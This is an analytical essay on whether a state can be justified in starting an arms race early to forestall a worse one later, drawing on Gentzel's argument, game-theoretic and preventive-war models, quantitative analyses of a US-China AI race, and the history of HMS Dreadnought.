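# Starting a race early because a worse one is expected later: when is it justified?

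## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

In an arms race, rivals build up a weapon or technology in response to one another because each fears falling behind. Arms races are expensive and sometimes end in war, so governments are usually advised to avoid them if they can. Some strategists nevertheless argue that a government can be right to start one on purpose. They compare an early race, which their side would start now and which they expect to win, with a later race, which they expect to come if nobody starts now and to be more dangerous. If the later race would otherwise happen, and winning the early one would prevent it or make it less dangerous, then starting now looks like the safer choice. People now apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence, though most of the relevant evidence comes from the history of weapons.

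Gentzel states the argument compactly in *In Defense of the Arms Races… that End Arms Races*, posted on January 15, 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. Gentzel grants that arms races are, other things equal, a waste of resources, but argues that it may still make sense to start one if you think you will win by starting now, "provided that a nastier arms race is inevitable later". The short post lightly revises an entry written some years earlier for Gentzel's personal blog, and Gentzel did not expect it to reach LessWrong, so it shouldn't be read as a worked-out theory. But it states its two conditions, winning and inevitability, clearly enough to check.

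### Why rivals race when neither wants to

The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *Arms Races* (1958), defined an arms race more strictly than everyday usage does. He required two states, or two coalitions, that keep increasing their arms in peacetime because their purposes conflict or because they fear each other. A build-up on one side is not enough, so he left out the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which happened without apparent regard to what any other power was doing. The phrase "starting a race" is therefore a little misleading, because a government can only make the first move, which becomes a race when a rival responds.

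Rivals often do respond, even when the first mover means no harm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the dilemma: many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. In one of the article's examples, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese between the world wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but Britain had long needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies.

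Gentzel says arms races are often a case of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

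Two states, A and B, can replace the robbers, with "build" for confessing and "hold back" for silence. In each box of the table below, the first number is A's ranking of the outcome and the second is B's. The numbers show only the order of preference, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

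If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. So A builds in either case. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Some rivalries instead resemble the Stag Hunt, a game Jervis takes from Rousseau, in which hunters eat best if they all help to trap a stag, but any one of them may leave to chase a rabbit. In an arms rivalry of this kind, both states prefer mutual restraint even to being the only one armed, and they build only because they doubt each other. Reassurance can work here because neither side wants to cheat. It can also work in a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat with no fixed end, because a player who cheats may lose the other's future restraint. Whether a later race is inevitable depends partly on which of these situations the rivals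 are in, and a frightened state and a greedy one can look much alike from the outside.

The table also leaves out time. It presents "both hold back" as an outcome the two states can maintain. Jervis himself gives reason to doubt this, since a rival that is content today may become dissatisfied later, and leaders cannot bind their successors. Gentzel's principle is the extreme form of this worry. If mutual restraint only postpones a worse race, the box marked 3, 3 is worth much less than it seems, perhaps less than racing now, and the state that builds first gives up nothing it could have kept.

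That move is legitimate, but it deserves suspicion because people make it without noticing. In the first footnote of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memo in which W. G. Nicholson considered a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a railway, and Russia an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. He concluded in favour of building, but never considered the case in which neither side built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Anyone who calls the later race inevitable also rules out the case in which neither side races, though Gentzel does so openly, as a condition that has to hold.

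### Three reasons to start early

Gentzel's first reason is that an early winner can prevent the later race. Gentzel suggests that if the United States had kept building up its military strength after the Second World War, it might have had the leverage to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power at all. The argument depends on this leverage, which the payoff table leaves out. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, points out that models built on the prisoner's dilemma give states no option to use the weapons they build. A state that wants to use its lead to prevent a later race needs that option, or at least a threat that its rival believes.

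The second reason is that starting early may keep the number of competitors small. Gentzel argues that if neither the United States nor Russia had developed nuclear weapons quickly, many more states might have developed them later, at about the same time. Small groups can keep treaties, or deter each other through fear of retaliation, more easily than large ones. An early start also makes it harder for latecomers to enter. In a comment under the post, Gentzel adds that when the leaders agree not to race while other technologies advance, easy gains accumulate and more newcomers can achieve them.

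The third reason is that early technology is weaker and so safer to learn on. Gentzel gives the example of AI. If hardware is the main limit on building much more powerful systems, people who work on algorithms now can test a great deal before hardware becomes so powerful that even bad algorithms could do immense harm. (The worry about a stock of unused computing power is called compute overhang.) A footnote compares this with delaying the race, in which case research continues outside the military and one side's power to attack may leap suddenly when the race finally begins. Gentzel applies the same reasoning to drones, and would rather find out what goes wrong while the machines are only mostly autonomous and humans still control them.

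These reasons do not all rest on the principle that Gentzel states. Only prevention requires someone to win the race. A small field of racers can be stable with two powers in a standoff, as Gentzel's nuclear example allows, and engineers can learn from weak early systems whoever is ahead, provided that the lessons still apply to the strong ones. A failure to win would therefore defeat prevention as a reason but might not affect the other two. Showing that early work teaches useful lessons also does not establish that the leader can stop anybody.

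### What Gentzel concedes, and what a reader objected

Gentzel does not consider the arguments decisive, and asks people to work out the likely alternatives before judging a particular race. The political scientist Charles Glaser proposes a similar test in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, where he asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. By this test, a race can be justified or mistaken, depending on what else the state could have done.

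Gentzel's larger concession in the post is that whether a race is good basically depends on whether the "good guys" will win and remain good afterwards, since the first country or company to get far enough ahead might lock the future into a horrible direction. After one reader found this too subjective to be of much help, Gentzel suggested instead that racing may make sense where the near-term risks are low, the long-term risks are high, and the likely winner of an early race shares more of your goals. Gentzel would push for cooperation where the early risks are high or a worse actor is likely to win. Someone who expects governments to be better run in future also has a reason to delay technologies that concentrate power.

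The new wording is clearer, but the difficulty remains because "your goals" means something different to each government. If two governments accept the argument, and each is confident that it would win and that its own victory would be the benign one, both will start racing, even though at least one of them is wrong about winning.

In the most interesting of the comments, Gentzel partly withdraws the advice to race, writing that a state may not have to race at all if it can show that it would win. It could run a capacity race, competing in the ability to build a technology, to deter a deployment race, in which rivals build and field the technology. The state would develop a decisive capability and show that it could produce it at scale. It would then refrain from abusing the advantage and field only the useful, non-coercive applications. It could stop at any of these steps, though it would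 have to keep its specialists employed and in training to stay credible.

Rivals would also have to believe that the lead will last. If they don't, Gentzel expects a demonstration meant to discourage them to spur them on instead, as with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, or AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. In the comment, Gentzel doesn't explain how a government could tell beforehand which effect a demonstration will have. That seems a serious gap, because the same demonstration could have either.

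It is also unclear what winning would mean. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors added the outcome of each of his thirteen races. Of the twelve that were over, five had ended in war, three in arms control, and four had petered out. None was listed as ending because one side won and the other gave up, though one or two of the races that petered out may have ended that way. The races that ended in war had lasted about five years on average, and those that petered out about twenty, which fits Huntington's view that the danger of war falls as a race goes on. If he is right, a government that starts early faces the risky first years immediately, while the later race is still only a forecast. The averages are thin evidence, however, because war cuts races short and four of the five races that ended in war ended in the same one.

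Even a clear win may not last. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on gwern.net, asks those who want to beat China to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) what good it is to get there first and then stand by while the rivals catch up. Gentzel admits a related weakness. A reader had pointed to a snake venom that seems to have "won" an evolutionary arms race, because it attacks a part of the blood that its prey cannot change without harming itself. Gentzel answered that the prey might still change its behaviour. States and businesses also change their behaviour, and the contest shifts to a different area.

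The strongest objection, from another commenter, is that the nastier race was not inevitable. The commenter recalled that after 1945 some people expected trouble from the Soviet Union, but that most believed, sincerely or wishfully, that capitalism and communism could coexist. This does not quite show that the race was avoidable, since people can believe in coexistence and be mistaken. But if the commenter has the history right, a government of the time could not simply have taken the later race as given. It would have had to act on a forecast that most people rejected, and doing so might have helped to make the forecast true. Gentzel later accepted that critics could rightly contest the post-war example on several grounds, and would have put less weight on it in a longer revision.

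### Two arguments that resemble it

A government that starts a preventive war makes a similar forecast. It expects its rival to grow stronger, so it prefers a war it can win now to a worse one later. Racing early leaves more room for error because the racer builds instead of attacking. If the rival turns out to be weak or peaceable, the racer can slow down and bargain, having lost mainly money and trust, whereas a war begun on the same mistaken forecast would already have killed people. But a race meant to stop a rival from building a weapon can easily lead to preventive war. Suppose that in the late 1940s Washington had threatened to attack unless Moscow gave up its bomb project, and Moscow had refused. Washington would have had to either go to war or let the project continue, in which case its lead would have prevented nothing.

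The other argument that resembles this one is the excuse "if I don't, someone else will". It requires much less, because the speaker need not expect to win or to prevent anything, only that the thing will exist in any case. The tenth company to enter a field can therefore use it as easily as the first. At most, it answers an objection to entering by suggesting that staying out would change nothing. It gives no positive reason to enter, and the fact that others are racing doesn't give one either. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI developers may be racing, and may say that they are, when it isn't clear that going fast is good even for them. The argument for starting a race early requires a definite gain from moving first, either because a later race is prevented or because it does less harm.

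The argument holds only if a worse race is coming later. The early starter must also be able to win, at least if the aim is to prevent that race, and must then use its lead to change what follows. The following sections test these premises one by one, beginning with how likely the later race has to be to justify the risks of starting early.

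## When does starting now beat waiting?

Gentzel's two conditions, winning and inevitability, give no way to weigh a harm the government can be sure of now against a larger one that may never arrive. The deliberately simple model below, developed for this report, compares them using four quantities.

Let E be the harm that the early race does, and L the harm that the later race does if it happens. Both cover money, accidents and the risk of war, minus anything the government gains. Let p be the chance of the later race if the government waits, and q the chance that it comes anyway after an early start. Waiting then has an expected harm of p × L. Starting has an expected harm of E + q × L, because the government bears the early race for certain and may face the later one as well. Starting is better only if

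E < (p − q) × L

The right-hand side is the expected reduction in later harm from starting early. Calling the later race inevitable means setting p at 1, but that alone doesn't justify an early start. If q is also 1, the right-hand side is zero, and starting early only adds the harm of the early race to that of the later one. The table shows some cases with L = 100 and E = 20.

| Case | Harm of starting | Harm of waiting | Better choice |
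|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, q = 0.5 | 20 + 50 = 70 | 90 | Start |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.5 | 20 + 50 = 70 | 60 | Wait |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 20 + 100 = 120 | 100 | Wait |

If q is 0.5, the government should start only if it thinks the later race is more than 70% likely, even though the early race would do just a fifth as much harm as the later one.

Gentzel's condition that the early starter must win affects q. Suppose the later race has a 10% chance of happening if the government wins and a 90% chance if it loses. With even odds of winning, q is 0.5, as in the first row. Waiting would become the better choice only if the chance of winning fell below one in four, assuming that losing did no extra harm, which is generous. The 10% is even more doubtful. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* raises the case of a leader that stands by while its rivals catch up, and such a leader may not have lowered q at all.

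Gentzel's other two reasons for an early start, fewer competitors and safer lessons, can work without lowering q because they make the later race less harmful. If an early start left p and q both at 0.9 but cut L from 100 to 60, the expected harm from starting would be 20 + 54 = 74, against 90 for waiting. So a government can gain from starting a race even if doing so doesn't make the later one less likely, but it then has to show that the lessons or the smaller field would prevent more harm than the early race causes.

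A government can also go wrong by considering only its position relative to its rival. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the United States could finish a race ahead of China and still be worse off than it would have been under another policy. Both sides can lose in absolute terms while one gains power over the other. In the model, E and L are therefore harms to the government's own country, and relative power counts only as far as it changes them.

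### Waiting with preparations

A government can prepare while it waits. Under this policy of prepared waiting, it keeps the research, production capacity and intelligence it would need to catch up quickly if a rival started the race. Much of the harm of a later race may come from being surprised and far behind, so preparation can lower L even if it does not change p.

In the first row, p is 0.9. If preparation adds a harm of 5 but cuts the harm of the later race from 100 to 60, waiting prepared has an expected harm of 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59. That is lower than the expected harm of starting now (70) or waiting unprepared (90). Someone who compared only those last two options would have wrongly chosen to start.

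Waiting with preparation beats starting only if the preparation brings L below about 72. Preparation may also alarm the rival. In this example, the total would be 65 even if the alarm made the later race certain, but with less effective preparation the alarm could make starting the better choice. The burden of preparation also recurs for as long as the wait lasts. If it added 5 to the total every decade, then in the fourth decade waiting would lose its advantage over starting. The American decision on the hydrogen bomb is the best historical test of whether a country could have waited in this way.

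Waiting also gives a government time to find out whether the rival has a programme, and whether the technology is harder or more dangerous than it looked. The standard economic theory of investment under uncertainty assigns a value to this chance to learn, and predicts that players will delay when the uncertainty is large and they can still act later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the United States and China are nevertheless speeding up their work towards AGI because fear of coming second can outweigh the value of waiting. In its model, both sides race under a range of conditions even though each expects a net loss, because each would lose more by letting the other lead. This explains why racing is rational for each side given what the other does, but it doesn't show that the race is justified.

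### The rival's reaction

A government cannot estimate p and q without a view of its rival, and the rival's conduct depends partly on the government's. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but the choice is harder with an insecure one because of the security dilemma.

In the model, a greedy rival makes p high because it will race even if unprovoked. This alone doesn't favour an early start, since a greedy rival that loses one race may look for another, which keeps q high too. An insecure rival might never race if left alone, so p is low, but an early start gives it a reason to race. q may then be higher than p, which would make the right-hand side of the inequality negative and starting a mistake, however little harm the early race would do.

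The forecast can also bring about what it predicts. Suppose two governments both face the numbers in the first row, and for each, the later race would begin with a move by the other. Each will start if it thinks the chance of that move is above 70%. With the same harms, both will therefore start if they put the chance at 80% and wait if they put it at 50%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pair of outcomes in a much more careful model of two AI firms, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, while safety work advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety work, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The risk may grow as the gap widens.

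Whether the firms race depends mainly on the size of that risk. When it is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing course on its own. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back out of self-interest. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so two firms with the same interests could end up in either. Faster safety progress favours restraint, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work moves almost as fast as the firms can.

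Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A longer delay lets a firm that abandons restraint build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This is a problem for prepared waiting, because a rival can't easily see research held in reserve. A government that wants to prepare without provoking its rival therefore has some reason to reveal that research, though Gentzel's Sputnik example suggests that a visible capability can also provoke.

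Sometimes a state should hold back even if it is sure that its rival won't. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful work) or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which both states would suffer. They then vary how far apart the states are and how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the prize. There are four possible results:

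- If the states are close and care more about losing than about catastrophe, they both race.
- If they fear catastrophe more, both prefer a joint pause, but each will keep to it only if it trusts the other.
- If they fear it enough, each does best to pause whatever the other does, because racing would add to a danger that it shares.
- If one state is well ahead, it may do best to pause while the other does best to race and try to overtake it.

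In the last case, the leader is right to hold back even though its rival races anyway, so a high p is not always a reason to start. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause are limited now but becoming more common, as more people see loss of control over AI as a serious danger. Their evidence for that trend is largely open letters, expert statements and opinion polls, which may be weak evidence of what governments believe.

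### Why a promise to hold back may not help

If a race would hurt both sides, they could make a deal instead of starting one. The theory of preventive war explains why a deal can fail even when both sides want one and neither is greedy or misinformed.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys things both sides value, some peaceful settlement should always suit both of them better. A theory of war therefore has to explain what stops them from reaching it. A rising power should want to avoid war while it is still weak, and it could offer concessions now and promise more later. But nobody can hold it to those promises once it is strong enough to demand better terms. The declining power foresees this and may prefer to fight first. In Fearon's account, it may do so even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept"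 later.

Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that no credible promise can prevent a war when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. This surplus is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could secure for itself by fighting.

A numerical example shows how the promise fails. Suppose a declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year and a 40% chance from next year onwards. Suppose also that war destroys a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, and the winner keeps the rest permanently.

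1. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize.
2. The rising state can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. It could offer its rival 0.6 for ever and keep 0.4, and both would do better than by fighting.
3. From next year, however, the rising state could expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a war. It would then refuse to settle for 0.4, whatever it had promised.
4. The declining state would be left with at most 0.52, which is less than the 0.56 it can expect from fighting now.

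If the declining state cares enough about the long run, even getting the whole prize for the first year would not make up for what it expects to lose later. So it fights, even though both sides can see an arrangement they would prefer.

For states this patient, Powell's condition becomes Δ × (1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, it would have to fall by more than 100 points, which is impossible. "Better now than later" can therefore be a rational argument for war only when war would destroy little of the prize compared with the coming shift in power.

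In the models of both Fearon and Powell, the winner of a war gets its way forever, which amounts to assuming that q is zero. A race is less final, because the loser keeps its scientists and factories, and usually its reasons for competing. A government that uses the argument for preventive war to justify an early race therefore has to explain what will make its lead permanent. A race usually costs less than a war, so a smaller shift might seem enough to justify one, and this is probably part of why an early race appeals to people who would never support a preventive war. But if keeping the lead would take force, the low cost of racing no longer applies.

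The speed of the shift also matters. Powell discusses states that bargain over territory that brings military strength, so each concession weakens the state that makes it. If small concessions cause only small changes in power, the states avoid war by bargaining step by step, even as the weaker state's losses add up. War becomes likely when one concession causes a sudden, large shift in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. By analogy, a technology that improves gradually leaves more room for repeated deals than one that may suddenly give its owner an overwhelming advantage.

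Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so removes other states' motive to attack it. European powers sometimes did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains. Giving up the factories that could make a weapon is much harder to reverse than promising not to build it, since a state can easily break that promise once the weapon would be useful.

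The early starter also has a commitment problem, because it becomes the rising power as soon as its programme looks likely to succeed. Its rival then has to consider whether to strike before the lead becomes decisive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. This risk belongs in E, but people who describe the early race as the mild one can easily leave it out.

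### Glaser's test of a build-up

Glaser's 2004 test is stricter than the inequality because it requires a build-up to be the best policy available to the state. In the worked example, starting early leads to a loss of 70, compared with 90 for waiting unprepared, but it fails Glaser's test because waiting prepared would lead to a loss of 59.

The test is also fairer to governments that arm. If a state's situation requires a build-up, Glaser regards arming as its best policy, even when the build-up may provoke a war. A bad outcome doesn't prove that starting an arms race was a mistake, since the alternatives could have ended worse. A build-up is self-defeating, or "suboptimal" in his term, when it fits the state's situation poorly and leaves the state less secure than another policy would have. Such races make war unnecessarily likely.

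According to Thomas Pankratz's review of the article for the Austrian defence ministry (BMLV), Glaser examined the build-ups of the German navy from 1898 to the First World War, the German army from 1912 to 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. Glaser concluded that nearly all the states had armed suboptimally. Pankratz found the reasoning coherent but doubted that such historical cases can guide policy now, partly because they involve great powers of roughly equal standing. The cases are also few, and judging them requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Still, if governments misjudge these decisions as often as Glaser thinks, a government that finds a small advantage in starting now should distrust its own figures.

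### An attempt to put numbers on an AI race

Few people who argue for or against racing China to advanced AI state their probabilities. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states them. It uses a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and averages the results over many thousands of repetitions. The post assigns a value of 0 to human extinction and 1 to a future in which a joint international project builds advanced AI without time pressure and humanity survives.

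The table gives the average inputs. The last column multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future that follows.

| Who builds advanced AI first | Risk of extinction | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, with the United States not racing | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
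| A joint project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

To decide who wins the race, the model draws a date for each country from a wide range, with China's range set one year later. Racing averaged 0.754 and not racing 0.722, which surprised niplav. In the post's next scenario, the United States tries to persuade China to join the joint project instead of racing. This policy is worth 0.748 if the chance of success is 10%, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 if the chance is 20%, which is more than racing.

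The post's summary says that seeking a joint project is better if the chance of success is at least 20%, but niplav tested only two values. Based on the averages, the break-even point is about 12%. That changes the practical conclusion, because one character in the post's dialogue finds 10% believable and 20% too high.

The result is also sensitive to the risk of catastrophe from an American-led race. If everything else stays the same, racing becomes worse than not racing once that risk passes about 16%. The model uses 10%, but niplav's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe is about 55%. Replying to a reader, niplav later put it at about 60%, mostly from races, and about 45% without one, and explained that the post used figures meant to suit its median reader. With those two estimates and the model's other values, even a certain American victory would be worth only 0.38, while not racing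 would be worth 0.47, so niplav's own beliefs favor not racing, contrary to the post's title.

Another feature of the model has the opposite effect. Because it draws the two countries' dates independently from wide ranges, China's one-year lag barely affects who wins, and the United States comes first only about 53% of the time. A single simulation can make advanced AI easy for China to build and hard for the United States, though the difficulty should be much the same for both. niplav acknowledged the problem but thought its effect might be slight. The actual American lead may also be larger than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a tenfold advantage in compute, worth one or two years.

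One reader suggested drawing a single American date and placing China's a year after it, give or take a year. niplav replied that the model now linked the dates and that the values had not changed perceptibly. If the change followed the suggestion, that lack of change is hard to reconcile with the model's averages. The United States would win about 84% of the time, and racing would be worth about 0.82. A joint project would then need a 38% chance of success to be the better choice, and racing would remain the better choice until the extinction risk of an American-led race passed about 22%. A guaranteed American win would raise that limit only to about 24%, so in this model the danger of the race matters more than who is likely to win it.

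Other readers objected to the model's structure. One thought it assumed its conclusion by treating the difficulty of making AI safe as largely independent of effort, when the main complaint about races is that they reward developers who put less effort into safety. niplav answered that effort does count in the model, because the Chinese risk falls by five percentage points without a race and a joint project has a risk of 2%. Another reader objected that the calculation treats China's conduct as fixed, when two countries that would both prefer slower progress are in a prisoner's dilemma. niplav agreed that this was missing and regretted not knowing how to include it.

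Another reader thought that so many arbitrary inputs gave a false impression of precision, and that one might as well rank the outcomes. niplav replied that a ranking can't show which action is best unless one also knows how likely each outcome is. That is right, but the gap between 0.754 and 0.722 is too small to rely on heavily, since it disappears if the value of a future led by an unhurried China is set at 0.89 instead of 0.85.

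The most important objection is to the model's definition of "not racing", in which the United States gives up for good and China develops advanced AI alone. Several readers said that few supporters of a pause want this, and that most would pause to see whether China would cooperate and resume if it refused. A supporter of an international project added that the United States can campaign for a treaty and keep racing until China signs, and that China would have little reason to negotiate if it knew that the United States would not compete.

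*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that international cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could limit the risk of a rival gaining a decisive advantage, with a much lower risk of catastrophe than racing would carry. It also argues that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think and that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. In the inequality, these claims mean that E is larger than supporters assume and that winning would lower q by less.

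niplav's analysis has no place for q, because it contains no later race. It compares racing with surrender, and leaves out a United States that holds back while staying able to catch up. Its figures therefore can't show whether starting now is better than prepared waiting.

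## Did Britain gain by building the Dreadnought first?

Anyone who argues for an early start has to guess whether the later race will come. Britain was the first to build a new kind of battleship, and in 1905 its navy had better evidence than most because several foreign navies were already working towards one.

Battleships of the time usually carried four heavy guns and a larger number of medium ones. As fighting ranges grew, gunners had trouble correcting their aim because splashes from the smaller shells hid those from the larger ones. A ship armed only with the heaviest guns avoided this problem and hit harder. HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines that made it the fastest battleship in the world. Later ships of this type became known as dreadnoughts, and older battleships as pre-dreadnoughts.

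### Was the forecast right?

In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan in *Jane's Fighting Ships* for an ideal British battleship with twelve 12-inch guns. That year an American lieutenant, Homer Poundstone, proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, finds it inconceivable that Admiral John Fisher missed either article. Fisher became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, in October 1904 and set up a design committee that December. By then, according to the naval history site Navy General Board, Japan and the United States were both developing all-big-gun ships.

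Japan laid down the Satsuma in May 1905, five months before Britain laid down the Dreadnought. Japan planned to give the ship twelve 12-inch guns but ran short of them, and finished it in 1910 with four 12-inch and twelve 10-inch guns. The United States began designing the South Carolina, with eight 12-inch guns, in 1904, laid it down in December 1906 and commissioned it in March 1910. So even without the Dreadnought, some navy would probably have had an all-big-gun battleship by about 1910.

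The evidence is weaker for Germany, the rival that came to matter most. In January 1905 the Kaiser approved a battleship with the usual mixture of guns. The Germans then learned how strong the latest British ships were, and that the next ones would be stronger still, and in March he approved a design with eight 11-inch guns. So Germany changed its design before the Dreadnought existed, but in response to British plans. The historian John Brooks argued in 2007 that only the United States was moving towards such a ship, and that Germany would not have considered one without news of the Dreadnought. The Satsuma counts against his claim about the United States, but his claim about Germany looks roughly right. Fisher could be nearly certain that somebody would build the new type, but much less certain that Germany would do so soon.

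### What Fisher wanted

The naval historian Matthew Wright notes that Fisher made a rule of never explaining himself, so historians have had to infer his reasons for building the Dreadnought. Saving money was certainly one of them. The government wanted a cheaper navy, and according to Navy General Board, a policy summary that Fisher assembled in January 1907 presents cost-effectiveness as the ship's main advantage.

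Ross thinks that Fisher did not want battleships at all. In 1904 Fisher wrote that submarines and torpedo craft had made existing battleships useless. He hoped to defend the British coast with those cheaper vessels and to protect trade overseas with battlecruisers, which had a battleship's guns but more speed and less armour. On this reading, the Dreadnought was meant to prove the new engines and guns to doubters by putting them on a type of ship they respected. Fisher's plan failed when a committee he had chosen himself recommended in January 1906 that the next year's large ships should all be dreadnoughts.

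Fisher also wanted to build the ship so fast that rivals would hesitate. Portsmouth dockyard launched it four months after laying the keel and finished it in about fourteen months, an exceptional pace even for Britain. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, Fisher stockpiled material before the design was final and delayed other ships, so the last two pre-dreadnoughts did not enter service until 1908.

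Fisher later thought the demonstration had worked. He claimed in *"Breezy" Lord Fisher*, a 1919 newspaper piece, that the ship "completely paralysed" German construction, and that Germany followed only after eighteen months' thought and had to build a new Kiel canal and do millions of pounds' worth of dredging. He was partly right. Germany laid down no battleships between August 1905 and the middle of 1907, and it did have to widen the Kiel canal, which links the Baltic and the North Sea. But the Germans were redesigning their ships during the pause. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, decided in the autumn of 1905 to match the British, and the German parliament voted the first money in May 1906.

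The delay gave Britain a lead. When the first German dreadnought, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, Britain already had four dreadnoughts and three battlecruisers, and no other navy had any. Yet Britain did nothing with this three-year lead that might have prevented the race. It could have demanded a limit on German building, or destroyed the German fleet in harbour, as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Fisher suggested such an attack to Edward VII, who thought the idea mad. Many Germans still feared one, which gave Germany a reason to build faster.

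### What the new type cost Britain

Britain had a huge lead in the ships that the Dreadnought made obsolete. Contemporaries and later historians have criticised Fisher for erasing that lead, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Tirpitz at first saw an opportunity, since the British and German navies would now both start from nothing.

The table compares Britain and Germany before and after the Dreadnought. The first row counts battleships completed since 1892. The second counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, from Bönker (2015), *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. The budgets are rounded.

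| | Britain | Germany | British advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, end of 1905 | about 47 | about 18 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, 1914 | 45 | 26 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Naval budget, 1905 | £33 million | £11 million | 3 to 1 |
| Naval budget, 1914 | £52 million | £23 million | 2.3 to 1 |

Britain's advantage shrank considerably, but the Dreadnought explains only part of the change. Germany had passed laws in 1898 and 1900 for a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, and would have narrowed the gap with ships of any design. The American and Japanese dreadnoughts, once finished, would have made Britain's 47 older ships obsolete anyway, so Fisher's decision only deprived Britain of a few more years in which those ships would have kept their full value. Those years might still have been valuable, because Germany would have spent them building ships that were about to become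 obsolete.

### Could Britain have waited and followed?

For much of the nineteenth century, the Royal Navy had let others innovate first because it could catch up quickly. *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) explains that Britain built so much of the world's merchant shipping that its yards could also build complex warships faster and more cheaply than anyone else's. The navy could therefore keep to conservative designs, study a rival's innovation, and then put its own version to sea in less time than the rival had needed.

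The best-known example is the armoured warship. France laid down the Gloire, a wooden ship plated with iron, in March 1858. Britain replied in May 1859 with the Warrior, which was bigger and faster and had a hull made entirely of iron. The Gloire entered service in 1860 and the Warrior a year later, and Britain's larger iron industry soon gave it the stronger armoured fleet.

The same policy would almost certainly have worked against the United States and Japan in 1905. The South Carolina took more than three years to build and the Satsuma nearly five, while the Bellerophon, the first British dreadnought after the original, took about 26 months. If Britain had waited for the Americans to lay their keel in December 1906, and had then needed six months to start its own ship, it could still have had a dreadnought in service by August 1909, about half a year before the South Carolina.

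Germany would have been harder to follow. The Nassau also took about 26 months, so Britain could no longer count on building a single ship faster than Germany could. If Germany had moved first, Britain's reply would have been late by the time it took to notice the German ship and start building. But Britain could still build more ships at once. Its 1909 programme provided for eight, against four a year under the German law. For perhaps a year Britain might have faced a few German dreadnoughts with none of its own, but it would also have had more than twice as many older battleships as Germany, which would have been of some use against so few dreadnoughts.

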